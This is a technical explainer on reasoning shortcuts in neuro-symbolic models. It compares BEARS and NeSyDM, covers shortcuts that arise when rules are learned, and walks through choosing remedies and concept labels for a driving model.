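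The entropy of $q$ is too hard to compute exactly, so two approximations were tried, both based on the network's predictions when every concept is masked. The conditional version measures entropy only over combinations of concept values that imply the correct answer. The unconditional version measures it over all combinations, which is easier to compute but also rewards spreading probability over combinations that imply wrong answers.

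### NeSyDM against BEARS

Two of the four researchers who developed NeSyDM also worked on BEARS. They re-evaluated the original BEARS runs, so some figures differ slightly from those in the 2024 paper. The table shows percentages, with BEARS applied to DeepProbLog.

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM, unconditional | NeSyDM, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half, digits right, training pairs | 42.8 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
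| MNAdd-Half, digits right, other pairs | 39.0 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| MNAdd-Half, calibration error, training pairs | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| MNAdd-Half, calibration error, other pairs | 86.7 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 11.2 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, digits right, training pairs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, digits right, other pairs | 7.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, calibration error, training pairs | 81.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
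| MNAdd-EvenOdd, calibration error, other pairs | 85.4 | 26.8 | 19.1 | 11.2 |

The conditional version was far better calibrated than BEARS on both tasks. The paper reports the same error on other pairs, 11.2, and the same standard deviation for both tasks, so one of these results may be a copying mistake. The unconditional version was about as well calibrated as BEARS on MNAdd-Half and somewhat better on MNAdd-EvenOdd.

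The higher digit accuracy is harder to interpret. On MNAdd-Half, the training answers fit the two shortcuts as well as they fit the intended reading. A model that chose among the three at random would get about 62% of the training digits right. NeSyDM did better than that, which suggests that its training happens to favour the intended reading on this task. Developers can't count on this happening on other tasks. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the model still got four out of five digits wrong, and its sums for new pairs were almost never right.

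On the driving scenes in BDD-OIA, NeSyDM had a slightly higher action F1 than BEARS (61.7 against 60.8), but its concept F1 (18.5 against 19.3) and calibration error (18.9% against 16.0%) were slightly worse. The calibration result differs from the overview, where Marconato and colleagues describe NeSyDM as matching or improving on BEARS.

NeSyDM's clearest practical advantage is that it can handle many concepts. In one test with 900 concepts of five possible values each, the model had to estimate how difficult each cell of a 30 × 30 map was to cross. A standard algorithm then found the path with the lowest total difficulty. NeSyDM's estimates led to a correct path 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best other method that predicts discrete values. These figures measure only the final paths, so they don't show whether the model was aware of shortcuts at this scale.

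Each run took between 1 and 17 hours on an older consumer graphics card. Van Krieken and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 600 hours, but they give no comparable total for BEARS. NeSyDM trains one model instead of 5 to 20, but it used 500 passes through the data for the digit tasks and 1,024 samples for the gradient estimates.

Prediction can also require a lot of computation. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per input to estimate the concept probabilities. With about 20 steps per sample on BDD-OIA, that is roughly 20,000 passes through a small network for every frame, compared with 20 for BEARS. Drawing 100 samples would require a tenth as many passes, but each estimated probability would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

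### Independent tests in 2026

Song and Hoehndorf ran BEARS as a baseline for their soft ontology method, using ensembles of three members and of one. A one-member ensemble has no diversity term, so its results show how the same extractor performs without BEARS. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Concept F1, one member | Concept F1, three members | Calibration error, one member | Calibration error, three members |
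|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 0.330 | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.184 |
| MNLogic (three bits) | 0.728 | 0.521 | 0.143 | 0.177 |
| MNIST-Add | 0.212 | 0.240 | 0.170 | 0.112 |
| MNAdd-Half | 0.271 | 0.296 | 0.233 | 0.118 |

Calibration improved by between a third and a half on three of the tasks, even with so few members. On MNLogic it got slightly worse, but the error varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

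The drop in concept F1 on MNLogic is larger, though also uncertain. The diversity term may be one cause, because it pushes later members away from the first member's reading even if that reading is correct. Song and Hoehndorf took the final concepts from a single member instead of the average, so their F1 scores don't measure the full method. They did not run NeSyDM.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf included both methods in the digit experiment from the previous section, where NeSyDM was better calibrated. Together with the MNIST results above, this suggests that NeSyDM is better calibrated on small synthetic tasks but takes longer to train.

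### Tuning without concept labels

Marconato and colleagues report that if the diversity weight in BEARS is too low, the members converge on the same shortcut and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single model. They also report that too high a weight produces members that disagree but no longer fit the answers well.

The second failure can make an ensemble uncertain about concepts that the data fully determine. On a clear road, only "no hazard" gives the right answer, so all members should agree, but the diversity term still rewards disagreement. In the BEARS implementation, which divides the divergence by its maximum of $\log t$, the second member of a DeepProbLog ensemble can lower its overall loss by becoming less certain that the road is clear once $\gamma_1$ exceeds about 3.3. Marconato and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 10, which includes values above this threshold.

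They chose the weights that gave accurate answers and high diversity on validation data, neither of which requires concept labels to measure. The best values varied widely between tasks, so a developer can't simply copy them to a new one. For DeepProbLog, $\gamma_1$ was 0.8 on the digit tasks, 0.1 on BDD-OIA and 0.01 on Kandinsky. The entropy term made no noticeable difference on the digit tasks, where they switched it off, but with the divergence alone they did not find enough consistent shortcuts on BDD-OIA and Kandinsky.

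Van Krieken and colleagues ran an extra search over NeSyDM's entropy weight to balance accuracy against calibration. Measuring concept calibration requires concept labels, so this search presumably used those in the validation set. They tuned the conditional version and reused its settings for the unconditional one, which may explain part of the gap between the two. A developer without concept labels might not find settings that work as well.

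A highly diverse ensemble can also miss important interpretations of the concepts. For example, twenty members can differ on turning lanes while all of them label pedestrians as red lights.

### Telling a shortcut from a hard image

A model can also be uncertain because the image is unclear. If fog obscures a figure at the roadside that could be a pedestrian or a red traffic light, a well-calibrated model should be unsure even if it has learned the correct concepts.

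An ensemble helps somewhat to distinguish the two causes, because the entropy of its averaged prediction splits into disagreement between members and uncertainty within them.

| Frame | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Due to disagreement | Due to members' own doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear view, shortcut | certain of "red light only" | certain of "pedestrian only" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
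| fog, no shortcut | half on each | half on each | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The average prediction is the same in both rows, so they can be distinguished only by looking at the individual members. Each member in the second row must represent a dependent pair of concepts. An ordinary independent predictor can't do this, so it would have to choose one reading or give some probability to "go".

BEARS also blurs this distinction, because its entropy term trains each member to be uncertain and its diversity term can make members disagree about foggy images too. NeSyDM has only one model, so there are no members to compare, but its samples give a weaker clue. When an unclear image leaves open whether there is any hazard, some samples imply "stop" and others "go". But samples that differ only because of a shortcut all imply the same action on scenes like those in training.

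The calibration experiments used standard test images without varying their quality, so they don't show how often either method would mistake uncertainty caused by fog for a sign of a shortcut. A developer could test this by blurring images whose concepts the data determine and checking whether the model's uncertainty comes from disagreement between ensemble members or is present in each member's own predictions.

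## When the rules are learned too

Every method so far takes the rules as given. Often nobody has written them down, so the model has to learn its inference layer along with its concepts. The concept bottleneck model from earlier sections does this with a linear layer. Deep Symbolic Learning, a neuro-symbolic model, learns a truth table with one entry for each combination of concepts. A self-explainable neural network computes new weights on its concepts for every input, so it has no single set of rules for a person to inspect.

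A model that learns its rules as well as its concepts can get all its training answers right even when the concepts, the rules or both are wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

### A wrong reading and a wrong rule that fit together

In their example, a model has to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model learns to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and to subtract the second output from the first.

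| Pair | In training? | Correct answer (1 = odd) | Predicted concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 3, 7 | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3, 4 | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 4, 3 | no | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Even with the wrong reading, the model would answer correctly if it added its outputs, because the parities of two digits determine the parity of their sum. It fails because it subtracts them, but subtraction fits the training data only because of the wrong reading. With the true digits, subtraction would fail on the third training pair, since 3 − 4 = −1.

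### Solutions that differ only in their names

When a model learns its own rules, its concepts are not named in advance. Suppose a driving model's first output is 1 when there is *no* pedestrian, and its second is 1 when there is a red light. Its inference layer has learned to stop if the first output is 0 or the second is 1. Under fixed rules, the inverted first output would be an error. Here the layer corrects for it, and a user can relabel the output.

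Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution that reorders the concepts or renames their values, as long as the inference layer undoes the change:

$$\alpha(\mathbf{g}) = \psi(P_\pi\,\mathbf{g}), \qquad \beta(\mathbf{c}) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(\mathbf{c})\big).$$

Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts, $\psi$ renames the values of each concept separately, and $\beta$ is the learned inference layer. Two yes-or-no concepts can be ordered in 2 ways and their values named in 2 × 2 ways, so 8 solutions count as the intended one.

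Renaming whole combinations doesn't qualify, even if the inference layer compensates, because an output can then stand for something like the earlier "exactly one hazard", which isn't a concept in the task.

Even when a model learns the rules, someone still has to work out which concept each output represents. Bortolotti and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the matching between outputs and labelled concepts with the highest total correlation. This requires a labelled test set, so learning the rules doesn't remove the need for concept labels.

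### How many more shortcuts there are

The shortcut count now runs over pairs of a concept remapping and an inference layer:

$$N_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{\mathbf{g} \in \mathrm{supp}(\mathbf{G})} \beta(\alpha(\mathbf{g})) = \beta^*(\mathbf{g}) \Big\} - C,$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that match the intended solution up to renaming.

With complete data for the two-concept driving rule, 216 pairs of an unrestricted extractor and a truth table fit the answers. Eight of these are intended and the other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. Many of the 208 are duplicates that differ only in table entries for concept combinations the extractor never outputs, and counting each set of duplicates once leaves 100.

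Learning the rules can also create shortcuts where there were none. The rule $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$ gives each combination its own answer, so it has no shortcuts when fixed. A learned table can undo any of the 4! = 24 one-to-one remappings of the combinations. Only 8 of these are renamings, and the other 16 are joint shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for small versions of the parity task in which the model processes each digit separately. The larger counts are estimates from an approximate solver.

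| Digit values | Fixed rules | Learned rules | Learned rules, no duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

Duplicates account for almost all of the enormous increase in shortcuts. Without duplicates, learning the rules adds one shortcut when digits can take three values and multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 when they can take eight.

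### Conditions for finding the right concepts and rules

The identifiability theorem from the first section extends to learned rules. Under the same assumptions, including extremality, a joint count of zero guarantees that every model that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts and rules, up to renaming.

Digit addition satisfies this when one network reads each digit separately and the training data contain all 100 pairs. If the network gave a 2 and a 5 the same value, the inference layer would give the pairs (2, 2) and (5, 5) the same answer, but their sums are 4 and 10. The network therefore has to keep all ten digits distinct, and the training pairs then determine every entry of the table.

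Gaps in the training data are more serious when the rules are learned than when they are fixed. Even if the extractor is perfect, an unrestricted truth table can contain any answer for a combination that never occurs in training, so the joint count can't be zero. BDD-OIA's training frames show only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so its answers can't determine such a table. A linear layer has far fewer parameters and may fill the gaps correctly, but only if it can represent the true rules.

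### What the trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on answers alone, five times each. To score the learned rules, they gave the inference layer the true concepts, renamed to match the model's outputs, and compared its answers with the correct ones. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 1. DeepProbLog is given the correct rules, so it has no rule score.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Rules |
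|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Digit addition | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Digit addition | Self-explainable network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Parity of the sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of the sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Parity of the sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
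| Parity of the sum | Self-explainable network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| CLEVR | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| CLEVR | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | – |
| BDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The results for addition agree with the theorem. On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning had a concept collapse of 0.80, so it used only two of the ten digit values, as in the example above. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the data.

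The rule scores on parity are about 0.5, no better than guessing, but they may understate what the model learned. A model that uses only two digit values never trains the table entries for the other eight. Its accurate answers suggest that its rule for the two values it does use is good.

A joint count of zero also protects a model only if it fits the answers well enough. Without its small entropy term, the concept bottleneck model for addition stayed at an answer score of 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37.

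Deep Symbolic Learning is missing from the BDD-OIA rows because its truth table would have needed at least four arrays of 2.1 million entries each, more than the researchers' hardware could hold.

### Labels for the concepts and labels for the rules

Concept labels can fully determine the concept extractor without determining the rules. If red lights always coincide with stopped traffic in the training data, a model that recognizes both perfectly can still learn to stop for only one of them. If it learns to stop only for traffic, it will drive through a red light on an empty road.

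Developers can also label the rules by giving the inference layer true concept combinations with their answers. Bortolotti and colleagues tested both kinds of label on a concept bottleneck model, using the parity task without even-then-odd pairs.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Answers, pairs like those in training | Answers, even then odd | Rules, even then odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
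| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With concept labels alone, the model got most of the missing pairs wrong. The rule score shows that the inference layer caused these errors, since that test gave the layer the true digits.

It is surprising that the rule labels failed on their own. If one network reads both digits and the layer adds them correctly, any reading that assigns each image a single digit and fits the training pairs also gives the right parity for the pairs missing from training. The layer evidently didn't apply the labelled rule to the extractor's actual outputs, perhaps because those outputs spread probability over several digits.

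Using both kinds of label together repaired the answers, but the rule score still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A developer should therefore test the learned rules separately, even when the answers are good.

### How the other remedies carry over

Multi-task training helps less when the rules are learned than when they are fixed. Adding the ambulance's answers to the driving task cuts the shortcuts from 26 to 3 under fixed rules, but only from 100 to 40 with learned rules, not counting duplicates. Further tasks can't bring the number below 16, because the inference layer can undo any one-to-one remapping of the combinations. To remove those 16, the developer has to restrict the extractor so that each output depends on a single true concept. Bortolotti and colleagues derive the general limit but report no experiment with multiple tasks.

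Separate processing was part of all their digit and CLEVR experiments, so the poor results on parity and CLEVR occurred despite it.

Reconstruction has the same limit of 16 for the driving rule. On the parity task with complete data, it should work perfectly in theory, because it forces the network to keep all ten digits distinct and separate processing ensures that the remaining solutions are renamings. But in the experiments it improved neither the concepts nor the rules. The style variables may have carried the digits' identity to the decoder, or the weight of 0.01 on the reconstruction term may have been too small.

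Entropy maximisation didn't improve the concepts or the rules either, even when combined with reconstruction and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning reliably reduced concept collapse on parity, but the concept and rule scores did not rise. The model evidently used more digit values without giving each one a consistent meaning. Additional concept labels were the only remedy that improved all the scores.

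The version of BEARS for learned rules trains its first member normally, then freezes that member's rules and trains further extractors to fit them. Because its members share the same rules, the ensemble can represent uncertainty only about the concepts. On parity, it scored 0.30 on concepts and 0.36 on rules, compared with 0.07 and 0.50 for a similar single model. The reported scores don't include calibration, which BEARS is meant to improve.

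These experiments did not cover prototypes, abduction, smoothing or NeSyDM, so the good results some of these methods achieved with fixed rules may not carry over to learned ones. More encouragingly, Bortolotti and colleagues cite concurrent work in which Goyal and colleagues proved that a variant of the concept bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts.

### Programs that need wrong symbols

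A foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, can supply the concepts without any training on the task. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They prompt the model to extract symbols from the input, then pass the symbols to an ordinary program that computes the answer.

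They compared this with Scallop, which trains a network through a given program using only the answers. The trained network sometimes reported symbols that did not appear to be in the input but led to the right answer, which they call symbol hallucination. The term here refers to the trained networks, not the foundation models.

Symbol hallucination includes reasoning shortcuts, but it also covers cases where the program is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the driving rule mentions only pedestrians and red lights, and the car in one frame stopped for a fallen tree. The true concepts imply "go", so the model can fit the label "stop" only by predicting a pedestrian or red light that isn't there. In a reasoning shortcut, the intended concepts fit the label as well as the wrong ones do, but here they fit it worse, so training favours the wrong ones. Adding concept labels would only make the concept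 loss conflict with the loss on the driving label, so the developer has to correct the program.

Stein and colleagues found a reasoning shortcut in CLUTRR, a task where a model works out from a story how two people are related. The foundation model Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop's network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, which led to the right answer.

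To see how common this was, they took the examples the trained network answered correctly and the prompted model answered wrongly. The trained network got the symbols right in 0% of these examples for CLUTRR, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for a leaf classification task. These figures don't give the overall rate of hallucination, because they leave out every example the prompted model got right.

The figure for leaves comes from human judges, who had to assess features that are hard to see in a photograph. They disagreed with the trained network on 58.8% of leaf margins, 60.0% of shapes and 46.7% of textures. Agreement among the judges was only fair for margins and shapes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 and 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance) and almost absent for textures (0.05).

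Prompting gave better answers than training on some tasks and worse answers on others. The best prompted model beat the best trained one by 39 percentage points on CLUTRR and 15 on CLEVR, but lost by 31 on leaves, 25 on handwritten formulas and 11 on sums of five digits. The strongest foundation models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken them, so prompting's deficits may be smaller today.

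A prompted model is not trained on the task's answers, so they do not push it towards convenient symbols, though it can still misread an image. The risk returns if a developer uses the answers to choose between prompts or programs. In the parity example, a generated program that subtracts the two parities gets every training answer right, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring program could easily select it. Stein and colleagues did not test this because their experiments used existing programs. They describe inferring both the symbols and the program as the main remaining problem. Bortolotti and colleagues also leave large language models to future work in the January 2026 version of their paper.

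## Choosing and combining methods for a driving model

A team that already knows its rules avoids the extra shortcuts that come from learning them, but it must still choose among more than a dozen remedies. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues conclude that no remedy suits every application, because the choice depends on how much annotation costs and which shortcuts are harmful.

Suppose a team's driving model must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian, a red light or a barrier. The team has 40,000 dashcam frames labelled "stop" or "go" and can pay for 600 concept labels, each naming one object in a frame. The data and budget figures are illustrative, but the numbers of readings follow from the stopping rule.

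### Which confusions would do harm

The team first lists the other tasks the concepts will be used for. Suppose it wants to reuse the extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians and barriers. If the network reads each cropped object separately, and each of the three hazards sometimes appears alone, the network can give each hazard any of the three names and still fit the stop-or-go labels. That allows 3³ = 27 readings, of which only 4 also give the right answers for the ambulance. In all 4, red lights keep their own name, while pedestrians and barriers can each be named either "pedestrian" or "barrier".

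The labels therefore have to separate red lights from the other hazards, but the ambulance would still drive correctly if the model confused pedestrians with barriers. For a longer list of concepts, the team can use a solver to search for an interpretation of the concepts that fits all the training answers but gives a wrong answer under one of the planned rules.

A new use could change the target. If the team also planned a delivery vehicle that may drive around barriers but must stop for pedestrians and red lights, only the intended reading would work for all three vehicles. But the team can accept the shortcuts and stop here if nobody will reuse the concepts, formally verify the model or rely on its explanations.

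### Looking for a rule or a second task

A suitable rule would require no concept labels. The team considers a rule about position: an object at road level is never a red light, and an object above the road is never a pedestrian or a barrier. This would leave exactly the 4 acceptable readings. But among 100 frames with red lights, 12 show temporary lights on stands at the roadside. The rule would forbid the correct reading of those lights, so the team drops it. If the sample had contained no exceptions, the team would have kept the rule and used more of the labels for testing.

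The team also has 500 frames with a record of whether an ambulance could proceed. Training on these answers would also cut the readings from 27 to 4. However, the frames are the most direct test of whether the concepts still work when the rules change, and that test is no longer independent if the model has trained on them. Since the team can afford labels, it keeps all 500 frames for testing. Without a label budget, it would do better to train on half and test on the rest.

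### Checking whether the objects can be isolated

Seven of the eight combinations of hazards mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 readings fit the answers if the network sees the whole frame. Only 27 fit if it reads crops instead, so cropping is worth some effort.

The team runs a pretrained detector on 200 "stop" frames and finds 4 in which it missed every hazard. The true rate of such misses is probably between 0.5% and 5%. That is low enough to continue with probabilistic logic, which tolerates a few of these frames better than Abductive Learning does.

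If the detector had missed the hazards in 30 of the 200 frames, the team would keep whole frames as input and spread its labels over all seven hazard combinations, including the rare ones. The team would do the same for a concept that a crop can't show, such as which lane a traffic light controls.

### Spending the label budget

Processing each object separately works well with a few labels. Cropping prevents the network from reading a pedestrian differently depending on what else is in the frame, but it doesn't determine which name belongs to which object. A label supplies the name, which carries over to other scenes because of the cropping. In theory, one labelled crop of each hazard reduces the 27 readings to 1.

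Training can ignore labels that are sufficient in theory, as it did with the labelled 4 and 9 in MNAdd-EvenOdd, so the team plans for more labels. It uses 300 for a test set of randomly chosen crops, 30 for ten varied crops of each hazard, and the other 270 for whichever objects turn out to be most informative.

The best way to use the first 30 labels depends on the pretrained embedding. If labelled pedestrians lie closer in it to other pedestrians than to red lights or barriers, prototypes are a good choice. If night-time pedestrians lie among the red lights, ordinary concept supervision with both day and night labels is safer.

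*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* bounds the number of labels needed to identify the right reading. In favourable cases, this number grows only logarithmically with the number of readings, because each label can rule out a large share of those that remain. In the worst case, labelling every network output on which the readings disagree is enough.

### Letting BEARS choose the labels

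BEARS trains an ensemble of extractors to disagree wherever the answers allow it, so its uncertainty can show which labels would be most useful. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a Kandinsky task with 4,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test examples. Each example has three figures of three objects, and each object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The first two figures share a pattern, such as "all colours differ", and the model predicts whether the third has it too. The researchers cropped the objects using bounding boxes, because models given whole figures struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy.

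The experiment had four steps:

1. Hide all the concept labels, then reveal the shape and colour of ten red squares. Without these, DeepProbLog could not learn to answer well.
2. Train the model on the answers and the revealed labels. After the first round, it answered accurately by means of a shortcut.
3. Compute the entropy of the predicted shape $s$ and colour $h$ of each object:

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{s,h} p(s,h \mid \mathbf{x}) \log p(s,h \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

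4. Reveal the labels of the ten objects with the highest entropy, then repeat from step 2.

Plain DeepProbLog computes $p(s,h \mid \mathbf{x})$ by multiplying its probabilities for shape and colour. BEARS does this for each of its five members and averages the results. A third version used plain DeepProbLog and picked ten objects at random in each round.

With 50 queries, DeepProbLog with BEARS exceeded 90% concept accuracy. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, whether it chose objects by entropy or at random. Results for the other budgets appear only as curves, and it is unclear whether the 50 queries include the ten red squares. All three versions had high answer accuracy, whether or not they had learned the intended concepts. With 70 labelled objects, both plain DeepProbLog and the BEARS version had learned the colours, but the BEARS version was closer to the intended concepts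 overall.

Counting the readings shows why the method can work. Of the 72 readings that permute the colours, permute the shapes, or exchange colour with shape, only 8 are consistent with the red squares. All 8 give the same prediction for any further red square, so its entropy is zero and labelling it would rule out none of them. They give four different predictions for a blue circle, each shared by two readings, so its entropy is 2 bits. Labelling the blue circle leaves 2 readings, and then labelling a red circle leaves only the intended one.

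The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better labels, because it didn't test BEARS with randomly chosen labels. The BEARS version also used five networks instead of one and a concept loss weight of 10 instead of 25. If the nine combinations of shape and colour are about equally common, 40 random objects have about a 1% chance of missing any particular one. The plain model's random labels therefore probably covered every combination, but it still got stuck, which suggests that the ensemble helped in other ways too.

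The team therefore runs its own comparison, training BEARS once with 60 labels chosen by uncertainty and once with 60 chosen at random. If both models do equally well on the test crops, the team chooses the remaining 150 labels at random, because random selection is simpler and gives a more representative sample.

### Why an ordinary model asks about the wrong images

An ordinary model can be very confident about the objects it gets wrong. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to "red light" for every pedestrian, and 0.9 to the correct class for a blurred barrier. The entropy is 0.08 bits for each pedestrian and 0.47 bits for the barrier. If the team labeled the objects with the highest entropy, it would label blurred barriers and never discover the problem with pedestrians. In an ensemble where half the members classify pedestrians as red lights and half classify them correctly, each pedestrian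 has an entropy of 1 bit, so the team would label pedestrians first.

A single network given crops could also split its probability between "pedestrian" and "red light", but the loss on the answers doesn't reward this. A network that predicts the concepts independently from whole frames often can't express this uncertainty without also giving some probability to the wrong answer, as van Krieken and colleagues proved.

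To avoid labeling unclear images, the team should rank objects by how much the ensemble members' predictions differ, rather than by total entropy. It should also choose each round's ten objects from more than one drive, since objects from the same drive may show the same pedestrian.

For frames that the model processes whole, Marconato and colleagues suggest labelling either every concept in the most uncertain frame or only the most uncertain concept. With BDD-OIA's 21 concepts, the second option requires 1 label instead of 21 and avoids computing an entropy over 2.1 million combinations.

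### Deciding whether to keep the ensemble

The team can use BEARS to choose what to label and still deploy a single network. Deploying the ensemble makes sense if harmful confusions remain after labelling and the vehicle can respond safely when the ensemble is uncertain, such as by braking or alerting a person.

The team can use the 300 test crops to check whether the ensemble's uncertainty is useful. Suppose the ensemble misreads 12 of them. If it is uncertain about 10 of those 12 and about few of the other crops, the team keeps it. If it is confident about most of the 12, its members share the same mistake and it would warn too rarely. An ensemble that is uncertain in a third of all frames isn't much use either, because the vehicle would keep braking for no reason.

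Running time may also determine the choice of method, since BEARS and NeSyDM both need multiple network passes per frame. The overview lists smoothing and entropy maximisation as alternatives that need less computation but have weaker guarantees.

### Holding back a test that can expose a failed remedy

Although this choice comes last, the team has to set the test frames aside before any training. A failed remedy typically leaves answers accurate on familiar data but concepts wrong on combinations held out of training. On MNAdd-Half, DeepProbLog's accuracy on sums fell from 98% for the digit pairs used in training to 6% for all other pairs. Its digit recognition had been poor all along, but the high accuracy on the training pairs had hidden this.

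A remedy can seem to succeed on the usual test set while barely improving the concepts. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, adding BEARS to DeepProbLog raised accuracy on familiar sums from 71% to 93%, but digit accuracy rose only from 1% to 5%, and accuracy on held-out sums fell from 7% to 3%. BEARS aims only to improve calibration, so this isn't a failure of the method, but a team that looked only at familiar sums would have thought the concepts were much better.

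Driving is harder to test than addition, because a model that classifies every hazard as a red light still gives the right stop-or-go answer for new combinations. Testing on these combinations exposes the shortcut only if the team compares the model's concepts with labels or applies a different rule.

The 500 ambulance frames provide the different rule. The most informative ones show a red light alone, or a pedestrian or barrier without a red light. Frames with both a red light and a pedestrian are less useful, because a model that swaps the two still stops. The team uses 250 frames now to choose between remedies and keeps the other 250 for a final check, because the frames used for that choice can't also serve as an independent test.

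Suppose the first half has 100 frames with a pedestrian or barrier and no red light. If the model outputs "proceed" for the ambulance in 40 of them, the remedy has failed, even if the model's ordinary answers are 97% correct. If it makes no such mistake, the true error rate is probably below 3%, which is low enough to prefer this remedy over another but not to put the ambulance on the road.

When the model predicts concepts poorly, the team should use a confusion matrix to check whether the cause is a shortcut or difficult images before it buys more labels. For MNAdd-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues treated a concept F1 below 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut. That threshold is too strict for driving data like BDD-OIA, where even an extractor trained with full concept labels reached only 60.3.

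### Adding a second remedy

If the model merges hazards and the team can still retrain it, adding a term that discourages merging is sensible. Of the 27 readings, 21 give two or more hazards the same name, so keeping the hazards distinct would leave 3! = 6 readings that differ only in their names. The team could then rename the outputs after training, using labelled crops of two hazards, which would also determine the name of the third.

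The overview recommends using entropy maximisation, contrastive learning or reconstruction first and renaming afterwards, because renaming can't separate merged objects. The entropy term is risky if barriers are rare, since it favours equal use of every name. Before renaming, the team should check that labelled crops of different hazards still get different outputs.

Strong smoothing conflicts with concept labels. In the earlier example with pedestrians, red lights and a smoothing limit of 9, the model could give the true combination a probability of at most 0.75. Training on a label pushes this probability towards 1, but the loss on that label can't fall below −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29, however many labels the team adds.

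Smoothing interferes with reconstruction for a similar reason. The decoder needs the sampled concepts to carry as much information as possible. If the four combinations are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits. If smoothing gives the true combination a probability of 0.75 and each of the others 1/12, the sampled concepts carry only 0.79 bits. The decoder must then get the missing information from the style variables, which weakens its influence on the concepts.

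Raising the limit from 9 to 1,000 means the true combination can reach a probability of 0.997 and both conflicts nearly disappear, but smoothing then does little to reduce overconfidence. The team could instead apply a temperature after training, which avoids the conflict but lowers the model's confidence in good and bad concepts alike.

Each added term also has a weight to tune, and according to the overview, the combined loss can become hard to optimise. It is therefore better to add one remedy at a time and repeat the concept test after each.

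### The methods side by side

The guarantees in this table hold only under the assumptions behind each method. Most of them concern models that fit their training objective perfectly.

| Method | Labels needed | Guarantee | Main failure | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rules | none | a solver can check the effect | no true rule separates the concepts | low |
| Soft ontology | none | none | confident shortcuts escape the penalty | moderate |
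| Second task | answers to that task | never adds readings | both tasks allow the same confusion | low |
| Chosen examples | answers only | never adds readings | some shortcuts fit every scene | low |
| Separate processing | none, or object boxes | fewer possible readings | symmetric rules, inseparable objects | low, plus any detector |
| Concept labels | up to every combination | no shortcuts if labels are complete | expensive or wrong labels | low |
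| Machine labels | a few, for checking | none | wrong labels that fit the answers | one pass of a large model |
| Prototypes | about one per value | as for full labels, if concepts cluster | varied or context-dependent concepts | low to moderate |
| Reconstruction | none | no merging | swaps, complex backgrounds | high |
| Contrastive learning | none | none | swaps, alterations that change concepts | moderate |
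| Entropy maximisation | none | none | swaps, rare concepts | very low |
| Smoothing | none | limits the shortcut risk | mixed shortcuts, vague concepts | very low |
| Abduction | none in basic forms | limits the shortcut risk | reinforces early mistakes | moderate |
| Renaming | a few per value | exact if outputs match concepts one to one | merged concepts | negligible |
| BEARS | none | none for a small ensemble | members share a mistake | 5 to 20 networks |
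| NeSyDM | none, except perhaps for tuning | none | sensitive to loss weights | long training, many samples |
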